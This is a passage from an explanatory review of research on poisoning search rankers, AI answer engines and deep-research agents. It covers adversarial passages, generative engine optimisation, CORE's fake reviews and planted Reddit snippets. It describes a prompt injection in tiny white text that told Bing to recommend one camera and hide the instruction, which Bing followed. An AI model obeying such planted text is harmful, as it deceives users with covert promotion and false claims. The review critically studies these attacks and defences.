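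The toy vectors from earlier show why this can work. With two queries at (2, 1) and (1, 2) and two honest passages at (3, 1) and (1, 3), each honest passage scores 7 on its own query and 5 on the other. A poisoned passage at (4, 4) scores 12 on both. It wins because its vector is long, even though it points in neither query's exact direction. If the system instead uses cosine similarity, which divides out length and compares only direction, the right honest passage scores 0.99 and the poisoned one 0.95, so the attack fails.

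Results varied widely between models. Against Contriever, an embedding model trained without labelled examples, a single adversarial passage reached the top 20 for 84% of unseen questions in a collection of 2.7 million passages. Against four other models, one passage reached the top 20 for 1% of questions or fewer. With 500 adversarial passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, every model returned at least one of them for at least half of the questions. Passages built from general questions to attack Contriever also worked on a new subject, reaching the top 20 for 94% of questions in a financial collection.

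Zhong and colleagues also started each passage with a fixed false claim about the government and chemtrails, and optimised only the text after it. With ten such passages, the attack reached the top 20 results for 60% of questions. An attacker can therefore promote a readable message, although the text that follows it is gibberish.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, found that the retrieval model Contriever is unusually vulnerable, so earlier studies that relied on it overstate how vulnerable such models are. They tested nine models with a stronger attack. It was still hard to reach queries on every subject at once, but easy to target one subject, such as a public figure. Poisoned passages appeared in the top results for most queries on that subject, even though they made up at most 0.0001% of the collection, or about nine passages in 8.8 million. The attack needed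 only a sample of likely queries and no access to the collection. When the attacker knew the exact query, a poisoned passage consistently ranked first.

Other work has made such passages more effective or reduced what the attacker must know. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports success rates 15% to 17% higher than the older method's on a model called ANCE. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes an attack that needs no sample queries. The attack takes an existing document and generates text with different words but nearly the same vector.

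These attacks all depend on knowing the model. Zhong and colleagues found that passages made for one model worked on a closely related model less than 0.5% of the time, and never on unrelated models or on BM25, which matches words.

### Documents written by a language model

An attacker can also skip the editing and have a language model write the whole document. Some of the researchers behind CRAFT had tested this a year earlier on health questions. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, showed a model up to three examples of real health misinformation and asked for a new document on the target question. They call the method few-shot adversarial prompting, or FSAP. In one version the examples are about the same question, and in the other they are about unrelated ones. The attacker needs no access to the ranker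 at all. The harmful document d′ succeeds if it outscores every helpful one in the set H:

R(q, d′) > max R(q, d) over all d in H

The questions came from the TREC Health Misinformation tracks of 2020, on COVID-19 treatments, and 2021, on treatments for other conditions. Human assessors had labelled documents for each question as helpful or harmful. The study kept only the questions that had both kinds, 22 from 2020 and 27 from 2021, and used up to ten helpful and ten harmful documents for each. Two rerankers and two OpenAI embedding models ranked the documents.

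The reported measure is more lenient than the formula. It is the average share of helpful documents that each harmful document outranks, so a harmful document can score well without ranking first. GPT-4o's documents based on unrelated examples outranked about 90% of the helpful ones on average, and up to 97% with one reranker. Documents made by rewriting or paraphrasing existing misinformation often outranked fewer than half, and those made by reversing the facts in a helpful document outranked 59% to 72%.

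The "Liar" baseline, which gives the model only the question and the side to argue, did about as well as FSAP and reached 99% with one embedding model. The examples of misinformation that FSAP adds therefore did little to improve the ranking. The generated documents probably ranked high because they addressed the question directly throughout, which ordinary web pages rarely do. The experiment did not include truthful documents written by the same model, which might have ranked just as high.

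Many of the documents meant to argue the harmful side didn't do so. On the COVID-19 questions, only 68% of GPT-4o's FSAP documents and 31% of a smaller DeepSeek model's took the intended position. On the 2021 questions, the figures were 85% and 75%. Some of the "harmful" documents that outranked good advice may therefore have been harmless. GPT-4o also judged which position each document took, so the percentages are uncertain.

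### What the detectors caught

Fluency checks work well on gibberish. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2 could separate their poisoned passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly, because the poisoned passages were so improbable. Ben-Tov and Sharif got past common defences by making fluency part of the attack's goal. The 2025 attack that needs no sample queries produces nonsense, but perplexity checks still struggle to flag it. CRAFT adds ordinary sentences, and the altered passages had slightly lower perplexity than the originals.

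Spam detectors that look for repeated terms have the same weakness. At the strictest setting that Wu and colleagues tried, one such detector flagged 99.4% of keyword-stuffed documents but only 19.2% of PRADA's. On a sample of 100 documents, the same detector flagged CRAFT's texts about as often as untouched ones and flagged EMPRA's and AttChain's more often.

These tests don't show that CRAFT's text is undetectable, because the acceptability classifier looks for bad grammar, the spam detector looks for repetition, and neither was developed using examples of CRAFT's output. For FSAP, GPT-4o both wrote the documents and judged whether they looked adversarial. It passed 83% of the COVID-19 documents and 94% of the others.

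Tamber and Lin did much better with classifiers trained on examples of the attacks they wanted to catch. The better classifier missed 0.5% to 2.2% of passages with an inserted random or hateful sentence in familiar kinds of text, and 9% to 13% in a collection of COVID-19 papers. A second classifier, trained to spot hateful insertions, missed about a quarter of random ones and wrongly flagged 13% of unaltered passages in a finance forum.

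Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem at the scale of the web. The better classifier wrongly flagged about 1.2% of ordinary MS MARCO passages. If one passage in 1,000 were manipulated, then among a million passages the classifier would catch nearly all of the 1,000 manipulated ones but also flag about 12,000 ordinary ones. A search engine could use the flag as one signal among several, but could hardly remove pages because of it.

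Changing the ranker can take less work than inspecting the text. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of passage vectors in Contriever, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20 fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. The cap removes the advantage of the long vector at (4, 4) in the toy example, but it would not stop a fluent sentence that is relevant to the query.

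### How far this is from a real search engine

Most of these experiments attack documents that have already been selected as candidates for ranking, which is the hardest step. PRADA's targets were among the top 100 candidates for their query, and CRAFT's were among 1,000 passages that BM25 had selected. FSAP's documents competed with at most 20 human-written ones. Google's retrieval stage discards almost the whole index before detailed scoring begins, so a new page may never be scored in detail. Corpus-poisoning passages compete against a whole collection, but a search engine that chose its candidates by word matching would probably discard the gibberish before a neural ranker scored it.

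In the laboratory, the ranker's score alone determines the order, while Google also weighs links, clicks and site quality, and filters spam. A sentence that lifts a passage from 72nd to 4th in an experiment might move a page on an unknown site by a few places, or not at all. None of these studies measured how much of the gain would remain in a live search engine.

In *MAWSEO*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) came closer to real conditions. They built a private copy of a wiki with the same search software and vandalism detectors that Wikipedia uses, and tried to promote illegal online pharmacies in it. Their program inserted a paragraph that fitted the article's subject and mentioned the pharmacy. In 28% to 30% of articles, the edit raised the article's rank, got past the detector and stayed on topic. ORES, the Wikimedia Foundation's own detector, let 91.5% of the edits through. Lin and colleagues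 then built a detector that checks whether neighbouring sentences belong together, and it identified the edits with 95.1% accuracy.

The wiki is a favourable target because anyone can edit a page that already has a good reputation, and its software publishes each result's exact score. Smaller search systems may also be exposed. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that some products, such as the search engine Meilisearch, use embedding models that anyone can download, so an attacker can compute the gradients on their own computer. Many of these systems also feed their results to a language model, which may repeat the planted text in its answer.

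## Laboratory attacks on AI-written answers

An AI answer engine puts more steps between a page and its reader than a list of links does, and a manipulator's page can fail at each one. The engine has to decide to search the web, its search has to retrieve the page, and the language model has to use that page over the others it retrieved. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes the chance of a citation as a product:

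P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved | search) × P(cited | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an engine searches the web for half of all questions about Millbrook's water, retrieves the forged report in a fifth of those searches, and cites it in 80% of the answers for which it was retrieved. The report is then cited in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8% of all answers to these questions, whereas a laboratory study that gives the report directly to the model would measure a citation rate of 80%.

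A forger also gains more from getting a page into an AI-written answer than from getting it onto a results page. There, a forged report in fourth place sits below three links that may contradict it. An answer engine can state the report's claim as its answer without showing the reader those three pages.

### The original GEO study

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) named generative engine optimisation and reported the first experiments on it. The researchers collected 10,000 questions, along with the text of Google's top five results for each, and kept 1,000 for testing. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each question using its five pages. The researchers picked one of the pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in nine different ways, and measured how much each version increased the page's share of the answer.

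Their main measure gives a page credit for every sentence that cites it, with less credit for later sentences:

V(c) = Σ |s| × e^(−pos(s)/n) / Σ |s|

The numerator sums over the sentences that cite page c, and the denominator sums over all sentences. |s| is a sentence's length in words, pos(s) is its place in the answer, and n is the number of sentences. The scores are rescaled to add up to 100%. If an answer has four sentences of equal length, each citing a different page, the page cited first scores 35% and the page cited last scores 17%. The discount for later sentences comes from research on clicks in ordinary search, because nobody had measured how people read these answers.

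The second measure is GPT-3.5's rating of things like a citation's relevance, its influence on the answer and how likely a user is to click it. The table shows the average scores for six of the nine rewrites.

| Rewrite | Share of answer | Model-rated impression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| Citing sources | 24.6 | 21.9 |
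| More fluent wording | 24.7 | 21.9 |
| Adding statistics | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Adding quotations | 27.2 | 24.7 |

The rise from 19.3 to 27.2, a gain of 41%, is the source of the claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez notes that people often repeat this figure as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT, which the study didn't test. The closest it came to testing a commercial product was a 200-question trial on Perplexity, in which the researchers uploaded the pages as files. Adding quotations raised a page's share in that trial from 24.1 to 29.1.

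When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the top page lost 30.3%. They saw this as good news for small publishers, but the same effect would help a forger with a poorly ranked page just as much.

The study also did not strictly require the added material to be true. In one example, a page about robots gained 65.5% after the model inserted a claim of a "70% increase in robotic involvement" over the last decade.

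### What the retests found

Such rewrites worked much less well in later benchmarks. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kinds of rewrite on more than 1,900 queries, at least half of them about products and the rest general questions, news and debates. The measure was how many places earlier an answer cited a page after the rewrite. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject gave a statistically significant gain, all of them in product recommendations by GPT-4o mini. No rewrite helped significantly in question answering or with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics, one of the best methods in the original study, moved pages 0.53 places later in answers to general questions.

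The order in which the model received the pages affected its citations far more than rewriting the pages did. Moving a shop's product description to the top of the input made GPT-4o mini cite it 2.77 places earlier on average, compared with 0.36 places for the best rewrite. A search engine's ranking often sets that order, so conventional SEO may do more for a page's place in an AI answer than rewriting it for the model.

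Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different measures, since a page can fill more of an answer without being cited earlier. They add that the original study's position-adjusted scores support their own finding. This is hard to reconcile with that study's results, in which adding quotations raised the adjusted score by 41% and the raw word count by almost as much. The two studies also used different models and pages, which could explain part of the gap.

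Rewriting can even make a page less likely to reach the model. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test by Kim and colleagues (2026) that uses 171,003 documents and includes retrieval and reranking. In that test, rewriting only the body of a page reduced its presence in the top 20 retrieved results by about 9% and its final citations by about 6%.

Newer methods learn their rewriting rules from how engines behave. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that one of them, AutoGEO, consistently beat earlier methods. In SAGEO Arena, though, applying AutoGEO to the body text alone could cause larger losses than the simpler rewrites did.

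### Which pages models find convincing

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) altered pages that gave conflicting answers and observed which ones language models followed. According to Martinez's summary, the models strongly favoured pages that explicitly addressed the question, often over pages with signs of credibility that people look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

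In Millbrook, the forger's page may therefore influence a model's answer more than a careful laboratory report that never mentions "safe to drink." A close match to the question can outweigh a source's credibility, though credibility may still affect the answer.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, found that attacks on Bing's AI search worked better when the attack text closely matched the wording of the user's request. With a close match, the attacker's camera was the only product in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for other wordings.

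### Hidden instructions and persuasive text

These attacks are examples of what Nestaas and colleagues call preference manipulation, in which text leads a model to favour one product or source over its competitors. They published 50 pages on their own domain advertising invented cameras, books and news outlets, then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to search that domain and recommend something. One camera page contained a prompt injection in tiny white type that told the model to recommend only that camera and not to mention the instruction.

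Without an attack, Bing recommended both of two similar invented cameras every time. During an attack, it recommended the attacker's camera 2.5 times as often as the other, entirely because it recommended the other less often than before. Attacks also helped invented cameras compete with real ones. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one, compared with 57.9% for cameras from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm.

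The instruction could be on a different page from the one it promoted. In another test, a page contained an instruction for Bing to cite only an invented newspaper, which had its own page. This worked at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of the successes, the answer didn't mention the page with the instruction. A seller could therefore benefit from an attack and plausibly deny any part in it.

Explicit instructions worked best on the search engines, although sometimes greeting the model by name and praising the product was enough. Persuasion alone was more effective with plugins, the outside tools a model chooses from to complete a task. Ordinary praise in a plugin's description made little difference, but wildly exaggerated claims could get the model to choose it without any instruction.

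Training a model to ignore commands in web pages might protect against the hidden text, but it wouldn't protect against a page that makes false claims in the words people search for, such as a shop's page that wrongly advertises "the best and cheapest smartphones".

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier appeared on both Bing and Perplexity when four products competed. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks. Ordinary rewrites seem less destructive. Puerto and colleagues found that the average gain from rewriting shrank towards zero as more publishers did it, so publishers waste effort but end up roughly where they started.

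These success rates are for systems from early 2024. Microsoft acknowledged the problem after the researchers reported it that March and said it was building more protections.

### Steering the order of recommendations

A more recent attack, CORE, uses the engine's own rankings to improve the attacker's text. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, describe a loop in which one model writes a passage to add to a product's description. The target model ranks the product against nine others, and an optimiser compares the result with the desired order and revises the passage. The loop ends when the ranking is close enough to the desired order or after a set number of attempts. An attacker needs only to send queries and read the answers.

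Tests of the CORE attack used 3,000 Amazon products in 15 categories, always promoting the last of ten items. Before the attack, none of these items reached the top five. With the type of text that worked best on each model, CORE put them first 80.3% of the time and in the top five 91.4% of the time, on average across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

CORE can produce meaningless strings, reasoned comparisons or customer reviews. Fluency checks easily catch the strings. The reviews read almost as naturally as the original descriptions, but they describe purchases that never happened. This is fraud, and it might fool human readers too.

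*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then tested CORE on live web pages. The team, which includes three of the four researchers behind CORE, invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product page: the original and one from each of five rewriting methods, including CORE. They gave the links to ChatGPT running GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 and Grok, and asked for a ranking. With prices that differed by at most 0.2%, CORE's version came first for 76.3% of brands in ChatGPT, 66.3% in Gemini and 67.5% in Grok, compared with 17% expected by chance.

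This comparison favoured CORE, because only its text went through extra rounds of revision using ChatGPT's rankings. The results also varied with the order of the links. At equal prices, CORE came first on ChatGPT for 93.8% of brands when its link was at the top of the list, and for 73.8% when it was at the bottom. On Gemini, the figure was 82.5% with shuffled links, 28.8% with CORE at the top and 23.8% with it at the bottom. Position alone can hardly explain why the top and bottom figures were both so much lower than the shuffled one, so something else probably affected Gemini's choices.

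Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same descriptions as text, ranked CORE's version last on average and the original first. An attack's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

Kong and colleagues also checked the numbers in the rewritten descriptions against each product's specifications. All 80 descriptions from the "add statistics" method contained unsupported numbers, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". The check didn't cover reviews or claims without numbers, so it provides little evidence of how truthful CORE's text was.

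### One comment, many reports

Deep-research agents split a question into many searches and write a long report from the results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) shows that these searches often lead back to the same few pages, and that anyone can add text to some of those pages. Running many searches therefore protects the agents from manipulation less than might be expected.

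The Cornell Tech researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated content, meaning posts, comments and articles by ordinary account holders on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. More than half of the user-generated pages were on Reddit. To find useful targets, the researchers calculated each page's recurrence, the share of questions on a topic for which a system retrieved it. On at least ten of the 11 topics, every system had at least one user-generated page that it retrieved for two or more questions.

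This seems to happen because one long discussion can match many versions of a question. The same Reddit thread may help both someone asking how to cancel Comcast's internet service and someone asking how to avoid its cancellation fee. STORM found 48 recurring user-generated pages about cancelling Comcast, but only one about weight-loss supplements, where other kinds of source probably dominated. The researchers chose topics where they expected people to rely on community advice, so the average question is probably less exposed.

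To simulate an attack without posting anything, Zhang and colleagues put software between each agent and its search engine. For each topic, the target was the user-generated page that the system had retrieved most often in earlier runs without the attack. If the agent's search returned that page, the software added a short text promoting an invented product or business. Otherwise, it changed nothing.

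In the main test, the agents saw only the snippet of about 25 words that a search engine shows with each result, and the software added about 13 words to it. In one case, Co-STORM had recommended real restaurants near Austin. After a sentence praising an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, appeared in the snippet of a Reddit post, Co-STORM's report called Sol Azteca "highly recommended". The table shows the results for one altered page per topic.

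| System | Planted text retrieved | Report cites the page | Report names the product | Names it, if text retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, reports cited the text in 38% to 51% of cases. In the detailed results, that range is the share of reports that named the product when the agent had retrieved the text. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named it. Co-STORM retrieved the text in 60.6% of runs and named the product in 50.6% of those, for an overall rate of 30.7%. A page that turned up in more searches would therefore make the attack more effective, even if the agent were no more likely to name the product after retrieving the text.

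Adding the text to three pages raised the overall rate to between 33% and 46%. The rate also varied by subject. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports when its text was retrieved, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%.

The snippet test assumes that the search engine would show the attacker's words in the snippet, which might not happen on a busy thread. A second test avoided this assumption by giving the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. When three pages carried the planted text, 18% to 31% of reports named the product, even though that text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved.

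Medical advice was also vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues ran 460 questions about supplements, adapted from Reddit posts, through Co-STORM with planted snippets. The report mentioned a compound that doesn't exist in 10% of cases.

The simplest defence is to exclude user-generated sites. When the researchers blocked eight of them, Co-STORM used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and a language model's rating of its reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers describe this as a loss of quality, and argue that the rating mostly reflects how well the model writes and may miss the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but it means the actual loss of quality is unknown. They also tested only one system.

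### What supplying the page by hand leaves untested

*Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that most GEO research keeps the set of candidate pages fixed. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of a rewrite but assumes the page has already been retrieved. Even Counter-GEO-Bench, a test of defences that includes a retrieval step, starts from five preselected pages per query.

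Giving an engine a link is only slightly more realistic. Kong and colleagues' pages were on the live web, but the engines didn't have to find them among millions of others. When ChatGPT received only a link to the brand's main page and had to open the product pages from there, CORE's success rate fell from 76.3% to 46.3%. Nestaas and colleagues told the engines which domain to search because their pages would otherwise have ranked too low to appear.

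The deep-research study comes closer to a real attack, because the agents found the target pages through real searches. But it didn't account for the chance that a moderator might delete the comment or that the search engine might take weeks to index it. The researchers also didn't test the attack on OpenAI's or Google's agents, because that would have meant posting false content on the live web, which they considered unethical. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% in OpenAI's, so Gemini may be much more exposed to the attack.

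Getting a page retrieved can be the hardest part of an attack. Martinez cites a study by Sharma (2026) of 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of their products when asked about them by name. The products came up 3.32% of the time when the questions described only the type of product.

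## Field tests: planting pages on the live web

Field tests include the steps that laboratory attacks skip, because search systems have to find the planted page themselves. Researchers usually add an invented name or statistic to the page as a marker. If an answer repeats a marker that appears nowhere else, the marker almost certainly came from that page.

In the best-known test, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published a joke article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", citing a supposed contest in South Dakota. He describes the stunt in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini accepted his claim, although Google's data show almost no searches for the topic. Other public demonstrations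 have used an invented Google update and, on China's consumer-rights broadcast, a fictitious product. Such demonstrations show that the trick can work but not how often, because failed attempts are less likely to be reported.

Companies publish a commercial version of the hot-dog page, a list of the best products in some category with their own ranked first. Google's AI Overviews seem to be citing these lists less often. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that 83% of the AI answers that used such a list left out the company that had ranked itself first.

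### Testing spam that already works on Google

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested AI search on spam sites that other people had made. They searched Google for 11,800 terms, either trending topics or words associated with illegal content, and saved the top 50 results for each. They then used classifiers to find sites that used any of five black-hat techniques, and kept 200 examples of each technique, 1,000 in total.

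The first two techniques are keyword stuffing and link farms. The third, cloaking, shows the search engine's crawler one page and human visitors another. The fourth exploits a security hole in a respected site to redirect its visitors. The fifth, called semantic confusion in the study, hides illicit advertising inside copied legitimate text.

The researchers examined ten AI search products and tested nine of them, leaving out Google's AI Overviews because they did not appear reliably. They ran each query three times on each product, for 27,000 requests in total. They counted an attack as successful if the spam site appeared among the answer's final sources.

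The systems blocked 99.78% of the attacks. Out of every 1,000, about 157 failed because the system never searched the web, 828 because its search did not return the spam site, and 13 because the model left the site out of its final sources. The results for each stage imply that about 1.6% of attacks succeeded on Komo, a small search product, and 0.6% on Perplexity. None succeeded on ChatGPT. Semantic confusion worked most often, and keyword stuffing failed on every system.

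Some of this resistance was accidental. ChatGPT did not search the web for 75.8% of the queries, and in about 70% of those cases it treated the search term as a statement instead of a request to look something up. Rewriting the queries also helped, since 98% of the systems' rewritten queries no longer brought up the original spam site when Chen and colleagues ran them on Google.

The study concludes that AI search resists spam much better than traditional search, but its design favours that conclusion. The researchers chose these sites for their success on Google, so almost any other search system would look better. Even 50th place counted as a success on Google, although few people scroll that far and an AI answer usually draws on fewer than 50 pages. The study also used old models, GPT-4o mini for the ChatGPT test and Gemini 1.5 for the Gemini test.

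Chen and colleagues also tested attacks aimed at the language model. They built 450 websites in nine groups of 50, each promoting a different brand of the same kind of product. Seven groups used a new technique, such as breaking the text into short paragraphs or adding likely rewordings of the user's question. Of the other two groups, one had plain pages and the other used semantic confusion.

If technique made no difference, each group would have made up about 11% of the sites that a system retrieved. Pages with short paragraphs made up 28% on Perplexity and 65% on GPT Researcher, an open-source system, compared with 7% and 0% for plain pages. Pages with reworded questions made up 20% on Perplexity but 8% on Perplexica, another open-source system, where plain pages made up 20%.

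The study's claim that the best techniques "double the manipulation rate" compares these shares. The prompts told the systems to search only the researchers' own domain, so the comparison does not show how often such pages would succeed on the open web. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open any of the sites.

### One page on a topic with no other pages

For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) planted pages that looked like ordinary articles. They invented 56 topics in business, health, law, politics and technology, covering all five types of data void. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red because red shows up best in haze. Another described "algorithmic sanctuary zones", places where sensors and tracking are switched off. The team first checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing on each topic, then had it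 write a polished page of 700 to 1,000 words.

The researchers put 20 pages on a domain that was more than six years old and had links from other sites, 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to discover. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 responses.

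The attack succeeded in 31% of responses. Nearly all of these used the page's content and linked to it, while a few did only one of the two. The table shows the success rate by system and type of site.

| System | Established domain | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |

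Where a page was hosted mattered more than any other factor in the study. The 15 pages on unsubmitted sites failed in all 135 responses, presumably because the search systems never found them. Excluding those pages, the overall success rate was 42%. The established domain was older than the new sites, had links from other sites, and was set up so that Google indexed its pages automatically, so the study doesn't show which of these made the difference.

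Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the three AI systems, with overall rates of 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others. They concluded that users can't protect themselves much by switching, which is true on average but not for each type of site. A false page on the established domain was twice as likely to get into Gemini's answers as into ChatGPT's, while a false page on a new site was three times as likely to get into ChatGPT's as into Gemini's. Their statistical analysis didn't show this pattern because they assumed that the type of site had the same effect on every system.

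Breaking news worked best among the types of data void. A page claiming that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine responses about it. Questions that presupposed a conspiracy worked worst. A page claiming that governments use 5G towers to move people to rural areas never appeared, even though it was on the established domain. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions might trigger the models' safeguards, but didn't test this. Another possibility is that 5G conspiracy theories already have plenty of coverage, so the page had more competition than the one about green jackets.

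The success rate was 28% for sceptical questions, 31% for neutral ones and 34% for excited ones, differences small enough to be due to chance. Sceptical questions did make caveats more common. Of the 149 responses that used a planted page's content, 27% included a caveat, such as a note that no other source confirmed the claim. The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones.

The remaining 109 responses, about 22% of the total, presented the invented content with no warning. That is a better estimate of the danger than 31%, which also counts responses that included a warning about the page.

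The study also tested five features that earlier work on GEO had recommended: statistics, citations, technical terms, an early summary and safety advice. The researchers detected no difference in success between the 46 pages with all five and the ten with none, but with so few pages in the second group, they could rule out only large effects. In their preliminary analysis of 282 difficult research questions, however, ChatGPT had been more likely to retrieve pages with statistics, citations and accurate technical terms. The results may differ because these features help a page beat competing pages, and the planted pages had hardly any competitors.

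All the questions contained the attacker's own term or claim. The researchers assumed that someone had already heard about "Ulvexa", an imaginary supplement, in a parents' forum and then asked whether it was safe. They didn't test what happens when a parent asks which supplements are safe for children. That parent would probably be much harder to reach, since Sharma's study of startups found that ChatGPT recognised nearly every product by name but rarely mentioned one unprompted. Coaching people on what to type can help the attacker. When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to the neutral questions, the attack's success rate on ChatGPT rose from 29% to 39%.

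### Posting where AI systems already look

An attacker who can't get an old, well-linked domain can post on someone else's. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked 120 questions on ten AI search platforms, four from the English-language web and six from the Chinese-language web. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The 20 most cited domains' share of a platform's citations ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin.

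The most-cited host differed by platform, so an attacker would need to choose a host for each one. Reddit was cited most on Google's AI search and Grok, and YouTube was cited most on Perplexity. Some Chinese platforms also cited their owners' sites more than other platforms did. ByteDance's Doubao took 25.9% of its citations from ByteDance domains, 13.5 times their share on the other platforms.

On average, about 13 of an AI system's 20 most cited domains let ordinary users publish. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited domains. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting, and 18 published posts within minutes or with no visible delay. AI systems often cite Reddit, but it was harder to exploit because new accounts must first earn points from other users and moderators readily delete posts.

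The researchers then published 27 articles, one on each of three topics on each of nine platforms. The first topic was an invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", and the second was an invented keyboard. The third was a real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and the researchers added a made-up statistic to it. Over the next week, 17.5% of 1,004 AI responses cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker.

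| Topic | Platforms that cited it | Responses citing it | Responses repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The last two columns count only platforms that cited the topic at least once, starting from the day of each platform's first citation. They therefore show what happens after a platform has found a page, and their rates are much higher than those for the whole week. The invented concept accounted for 129 of the 176 responses with citations.

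A citation often had no visible effect on the answer. After first citing the articles about the invented concept, Perplexity cited them in 37% of its responses but never repeated a marker. DeepSeek didn't cite any of the articles.

Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. The researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days, but several platforms were still citing some of them when the test ended four days later. Deleting a false page may therefore not immediately remove its claims from AI answers.

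To check whether the result depended on the concept they had chosen, Liu and colleagues invented ten more topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a toy. They posted three articles about each and collected 210 responses per topic over a week. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one response. The tenth, a scented storage box, never appeared, apparently because the systems misread its name as something else. DeepSeek cited none of the ten topics.

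Nine of the ten topics succeeded, but by a lenient measure. If each response had only a 2% chance of citing a planted article, a topic with 210 independent responses would still succeed about 99% of the time. The actual rates were much higher than 2%. Across all ten topics, 32.4% of responses cited a planted article and 28.8% repeated a marker. Among the nine successful topics, the citation rate ranged from 22% to 58%.

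The invented toy did far better than the keyboard, with 18% of all responses repeating one of its markers. The keyboard may have done worse because its questions asked for comparisons and buying advice, which brought real keyboards into the search.

### Does the host matter more than the number of posts?

Liu and colleagues compared hosts by writing pairs of similar articles about five little-known travel destinations. They posted one article of each pair on a platform that AI systems often cite and the other on one that they rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the frequently cited platform appeared in AI answers first. The researchers then posted more articles on the less-cited platforms. In the best case, it took 20 posts before any appeared in AI answers, while in the worst, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citations within a week.

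Posting more articles on a frequently cited platform seemed to increase citations, with diminishing returns. One article on Sohu, a Chinese news and publishing site, led to 24 citations across the ten AI platforms, and 20 articles led to 128. However, the test used a different invented product for each number of articles, so some of the difference may come from the products.

For their final test, the researchers paid $14 to a company that sells GEO services. Posing as academics who wanted publicity for a recent publication, they asked it to promote an imaginary microscopy technique called PedoSAT. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the company had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated several of the invented details.

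None of those details had appeared in AI answers or web searches before the purchase, so the link between the payment and the answer is clear. But the test involved one purchase from one company, on a topic with no competing pages, and the researchers reported success on only one AI platform, so it doesn't show what effect a $14 purchase would have for a real product.

### Why the success rates are so far apart

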